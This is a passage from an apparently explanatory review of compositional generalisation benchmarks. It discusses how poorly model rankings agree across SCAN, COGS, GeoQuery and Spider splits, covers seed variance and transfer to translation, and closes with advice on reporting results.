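The four models form six pairs. T5 beats the other three on both splits, and BART beats the Transformer on both, so the splits agree on the order of four pairs. The recurrent network does worse than BART and the Transformer on GeoQuery but better on SCAN, so the splits disagree on the other two. This gives τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. If BART had scored 0.6% on SCAN instead of 1.2%, τ would be 0.

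### Eighteen splits and six models

Besides these four models, Sun and colleagues tested a recurrent network that reads the input in both directions and Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks. They used 14 compositional and four random splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. The mean concurrence across all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculated how well the results on each split agreed when they repeated the training with different random seeds, which fix random choices such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. The mean agreement was 0.76. An earlier study of other benchmarks had counted 0.8 as high agreement. Because the mean across seeds was below that, Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7, and only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached it.

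A model's score can vary widely between splits and datasets. T5 got 95.0% on SCAN's jump split but 11.1% on its third MCD split. BART, which is also pretrained, got 0.4% on SCAN's jump split but 67.6% on the same split of NACS, the reversed version of SCAN.

Sun and colleagues then looked for what makes splits agree:

| Pairs of splits | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|
| Both from human-written data | 0.54 |
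| Both from synthetic data | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different splitting methods | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same splitting method | 0.32 |

The large gap between human-written and synthetic data may have little to do with who wrote the data. The two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, both have database queries as their outputs. Eight of the ten synthetic splits come from SCAN, so 44 of the 45 pairs of synthetic splits involve SCAN. COGS is also synthetic, yet of the four datasets it had the highest average agreement with the others, at 0.36.

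Splits agreed slightly more when they shared a dataset than when they shared a splitting method, but neither was enough for high agreement. Sun and colleagues found that concurrence among length splits of all four datasets averaged 0.16 and ranged from −0.09 between GeoQuery and SCAN to 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery. SCAN's three MCD splits share both the data and the algorithm, but their concurrence with each other was only 0.51 to 0.57.

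Some of the high values raise doubts about discriminant validity. Five of the ten pairs above the threshold include a random split. Spider's template split had a concurrence of 0.84 with GeoQuery's random split, but 0.74 with GeoQuery's template split, so the random split better predicted which models would do well on Spider's new templates. High concurrence between two compositional splits may therefore reflect general skill at writing queries.

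### How much of the disagreement is noise

Six models is a small sample for this comparison. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. When six models are ranked at random, the standard deviation of τ is about 0.35, so a value of 0.22 for one pair of splits could easily arise by chance. The average over 153 pairs is steadier, but every pair uses the same six models, so another six might give a different average.

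Many of the scores are also close to zero. On SCAN's jump split, five of the six models scored 0.4% or less, so their order is nearly arbitrary. Sun and colleagues checked whether such splits lowered the agreement and found almost no correlation (0.026) between the average score on a pair of splits and the pair's concurrence. But this check could miss an effect, because scores are also bunched together on very easy splits. On the random split of COGS, five models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. If agreement is poor at both ends of the scale, the linear correlation can be near zero even though extreme scores lower agreement.

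Near-zero scores can also produce agreement by chance. On the SCAN split labelled "template", five of the six models scored 1.1% or less. Yet all six rank in the same order by average score as on Spider's random split, and the reported concurrence between the two splits is 0.76. T5 is the clear leader on 15 of the 18 splits, and those 15 form 105 pairs. If the other five models were ordered at random on each split, we would expect about one of those pairs to have the same order.

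Noise can't explain all of the disagreement between splits. BART scored 78.6% on COGS and the one-directional recurrent network scored 21.3%, but on SCAN's length split BART scored 0.7% and the recurrent network 15.3%. Both gaps are several times the variation between runs. The splits do agree well about the best model, since T5 came first on 13 of the 14 compositional splits. They disagree mostly about how the other models rank.

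A test can be good even if its results agree poorly with those of other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that two benchmarks for "reasoning" may disagree because each measures a different but legitimate version of it. Using a new verb and writing a longer output may likewise be separate abilities. Each split could then be valid for its own purpose, but a score on one would be weak evidence of compositional generalisation as a whole.

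### Comparisons with newer models

Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models ranked on many benchmarks, none chosen to test recombination. Benchmarks with the same score format tended to rank the models similarly, and format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure. This resembles the finding that a shared dataset matters more for agreement than a shared splitting method.

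Mainstream benchmarks can agree with each other far more than compositional splits do. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports τ between about 0.62 and 0.99 for mathematics tests. However, a strong model tends to beat a weak one at everything, so even tests of different abilities can rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as those from two benchmarks of the same kind. Adding much stronger and much weaker models to the study of Sun and colleagues would therefore probably raise concurrence, without showing that the splits measure the same ability.

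Xu and colleagues show a language model all 16 examples of a small task, with no train-test split, and ask it for a program that generates them. Each input is a string of four letters, and each letter determines four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. A program scores 100 if it handles each letter separately and makes no mistakes. It scores 0 if the program and the corrections for its errors are together no shorter than a list of the examples. The table gives average scores for six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025.

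| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 |
| QwQ-Plus | 44.0 | 2.9 | 23.3 |

The rule is equally compositional in all three layouts, but the model rankings for rows and columns have a τ of only 0.07, and those for rows and blocks have a τ of 0.47. Six models are again too few to estimate τ precisely, but the layout clearly affects the rankings a great deal, even without a split into training and test data.

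Pruthi and colleagues offer an explanation for why some studies contradict each other. They trained small Transformers to give the final result of a chain of functions and tested them on new chains. When the functions were random lookup tables, no two chains had the same effect, and accuracy on new chains was exactly zero. Padding the chains with a function that does nothing gave many new chains the same effect as a training chain, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Two researchers could therefore both split chains at random and report opposite results for the same network, depending on which functions the chains contain.

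They then controlled this factor with functions on strings, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels. They counted two chains as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. Accuracy was 4% when no test chain had an equivalent in training and 70% when all did. With a threshold of 95%, accuracy was 84% and 91% respectively, because many partly equivalent chains now counted as new.

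The effect also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict program outputs. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other implementations of the functions in the test, and only slightly otherwise. The researchers could not control length or structure in these real programs, so other similarities may have contributed.

### From SCAN to translation

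If SCAN measures something general, a change that improves a network's score on it should also help with other tasks. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested this on translation. They gave a Transformer a gate that can weaken the output of its attention, and combined the gate with three ways of favouring nearby words. The last column of the table shows how much the network's translations overlap with reference translations.

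| Version of the Transformer | SCAN, jump | SCAN, around right | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4% | 97.6% | 34.64 |
| Gate only | 17.2% | 85.2% | 34.28 |
| Gate, convolutions instead of self-attention | 25.7% | 38.4% | 33.44 |
| Gate, attention only to nearby words | 33.6% | 97.6% | 34.32 |
| Gate, learned weighting by distance | 43.0% | 92.6% | 34.66 |

Every change raised the score on the jump split, but none clearly improved German-to-English translation. Between those two columns, τ is 0.20.

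The version with learned weighting did help where training data were scarce, scoring 3.6% to 13.1% higher than the ordinary Transformer on translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala. The largest gain was from 4.43 to 5.01, so the translations were still poor. The version that attends only to nearby words did worse than the ordinary Transformer in all four translation directions, although its jump score was about ten times as high.

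Chaabouni and colleagues also built a translation test that resembles the jump split. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response) and "réponse spécifique" (specific response). For each of eight nouns, they kept only one adjective in the training data, so the noun always appeared in the same order. The 659 test sentences paired these nouns with adjectives that require the other order.

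The version with learned weighting produced the required noun and adjective 14% more often, in relative terms, than the ordinary Transformer. It succeeded on 43.3% of the cases the ordinary Transformer failed, while the ordinary Transformer succeeded on 21.5% of the cases the learned-weighting version failed. The gain on SCAN carried over to a test of the same kind and to tasks with little data, but not to ordinary translation with plenty of data.

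### The same network, trained again

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained one small recurrent network 50,000 times on the same task. The atoms were eight lookup tables, each of which turns any string of three bits into another. They trained the network on these tables and on all 64 ways of applying two in a row, but held back two of the eight possible inputs for each combination, which gave 128 test items.

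Average accuracy was 19.6%. About 2% of the runs exceeded 80%, and 0.75% exceeded 90%. At that rate, a researcher who trained the network 100 times would have a 47% chance of never seeing a run above 90%, and might conclude that the network can't do the task.

Liška and colleagues then took the starting values of one of the best runs and one of the worst, and trained 1,000 new networks from each. The two groups did about equally well, so the original difference must have come from the random order of the training examples. The networks from the good runs also learned less than their scores suggest. They seem to have treated the code for each combination as a single label instead of reading it as two table names, and they failed on combinations that never appeared in training.

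Results still vary widely between training runs of language models. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), single runs with increasing amounts of supervision suggested that performance levelled off and then jumped, but the average over three seeds per amount rose steadily. Two of the 24 runs failed to learn the task, although both had a low training loss and gave confident answers.

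Researchers usually report an error bar that covers only variation from the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining the same model with another seed caused roughly twice as much variation. Randomly sampling a language model's output can add more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across repeated runs of the same trained models on small mathematics tests.

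Different settings can affect scores even more than different seeds. In the translation study by Chaabouni and colleagues, an ordinary Transformer scored 97.6% on SCAN's around-right split, whereas the one Zhou and colleagues trained scored 19.9%. The higher score came from the best of many configurations, which may explain part of the gap.

### What to report

A study should train each model with several seeds and report every run, or at least the spread. An average of 50% could mean that all runs scored about 50%, or that half learned the rule and half did not. Such reporting is still uncommon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

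Researchers need several splits, preferably from more than one dataset and with a separate score for each. To judge whether two splits disagree by more than chance, they also need to know how consistent each split's own results are. Sun and colleagues measured this by repeating training. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares the ranking on a full test set with the ranking on a smaller sample of it, without further training.

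A claim based on a split should name the kind of recombination that the split requires. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) examines common datasets in this way and suggests that SCAN's random split may test only weak systematicity, in which words appear in new sentences but in positions they already had in training. T5's 95.0% on the jump split supports the stronger but still limited claim that T5 can use "jump", a verb it knew from pretraining, in commands of a familiar form after seeing it only on its own in fine-tuning. Its 11.1% on the third MCD split is a reason not to extend that claim to new combinations of larger structures.
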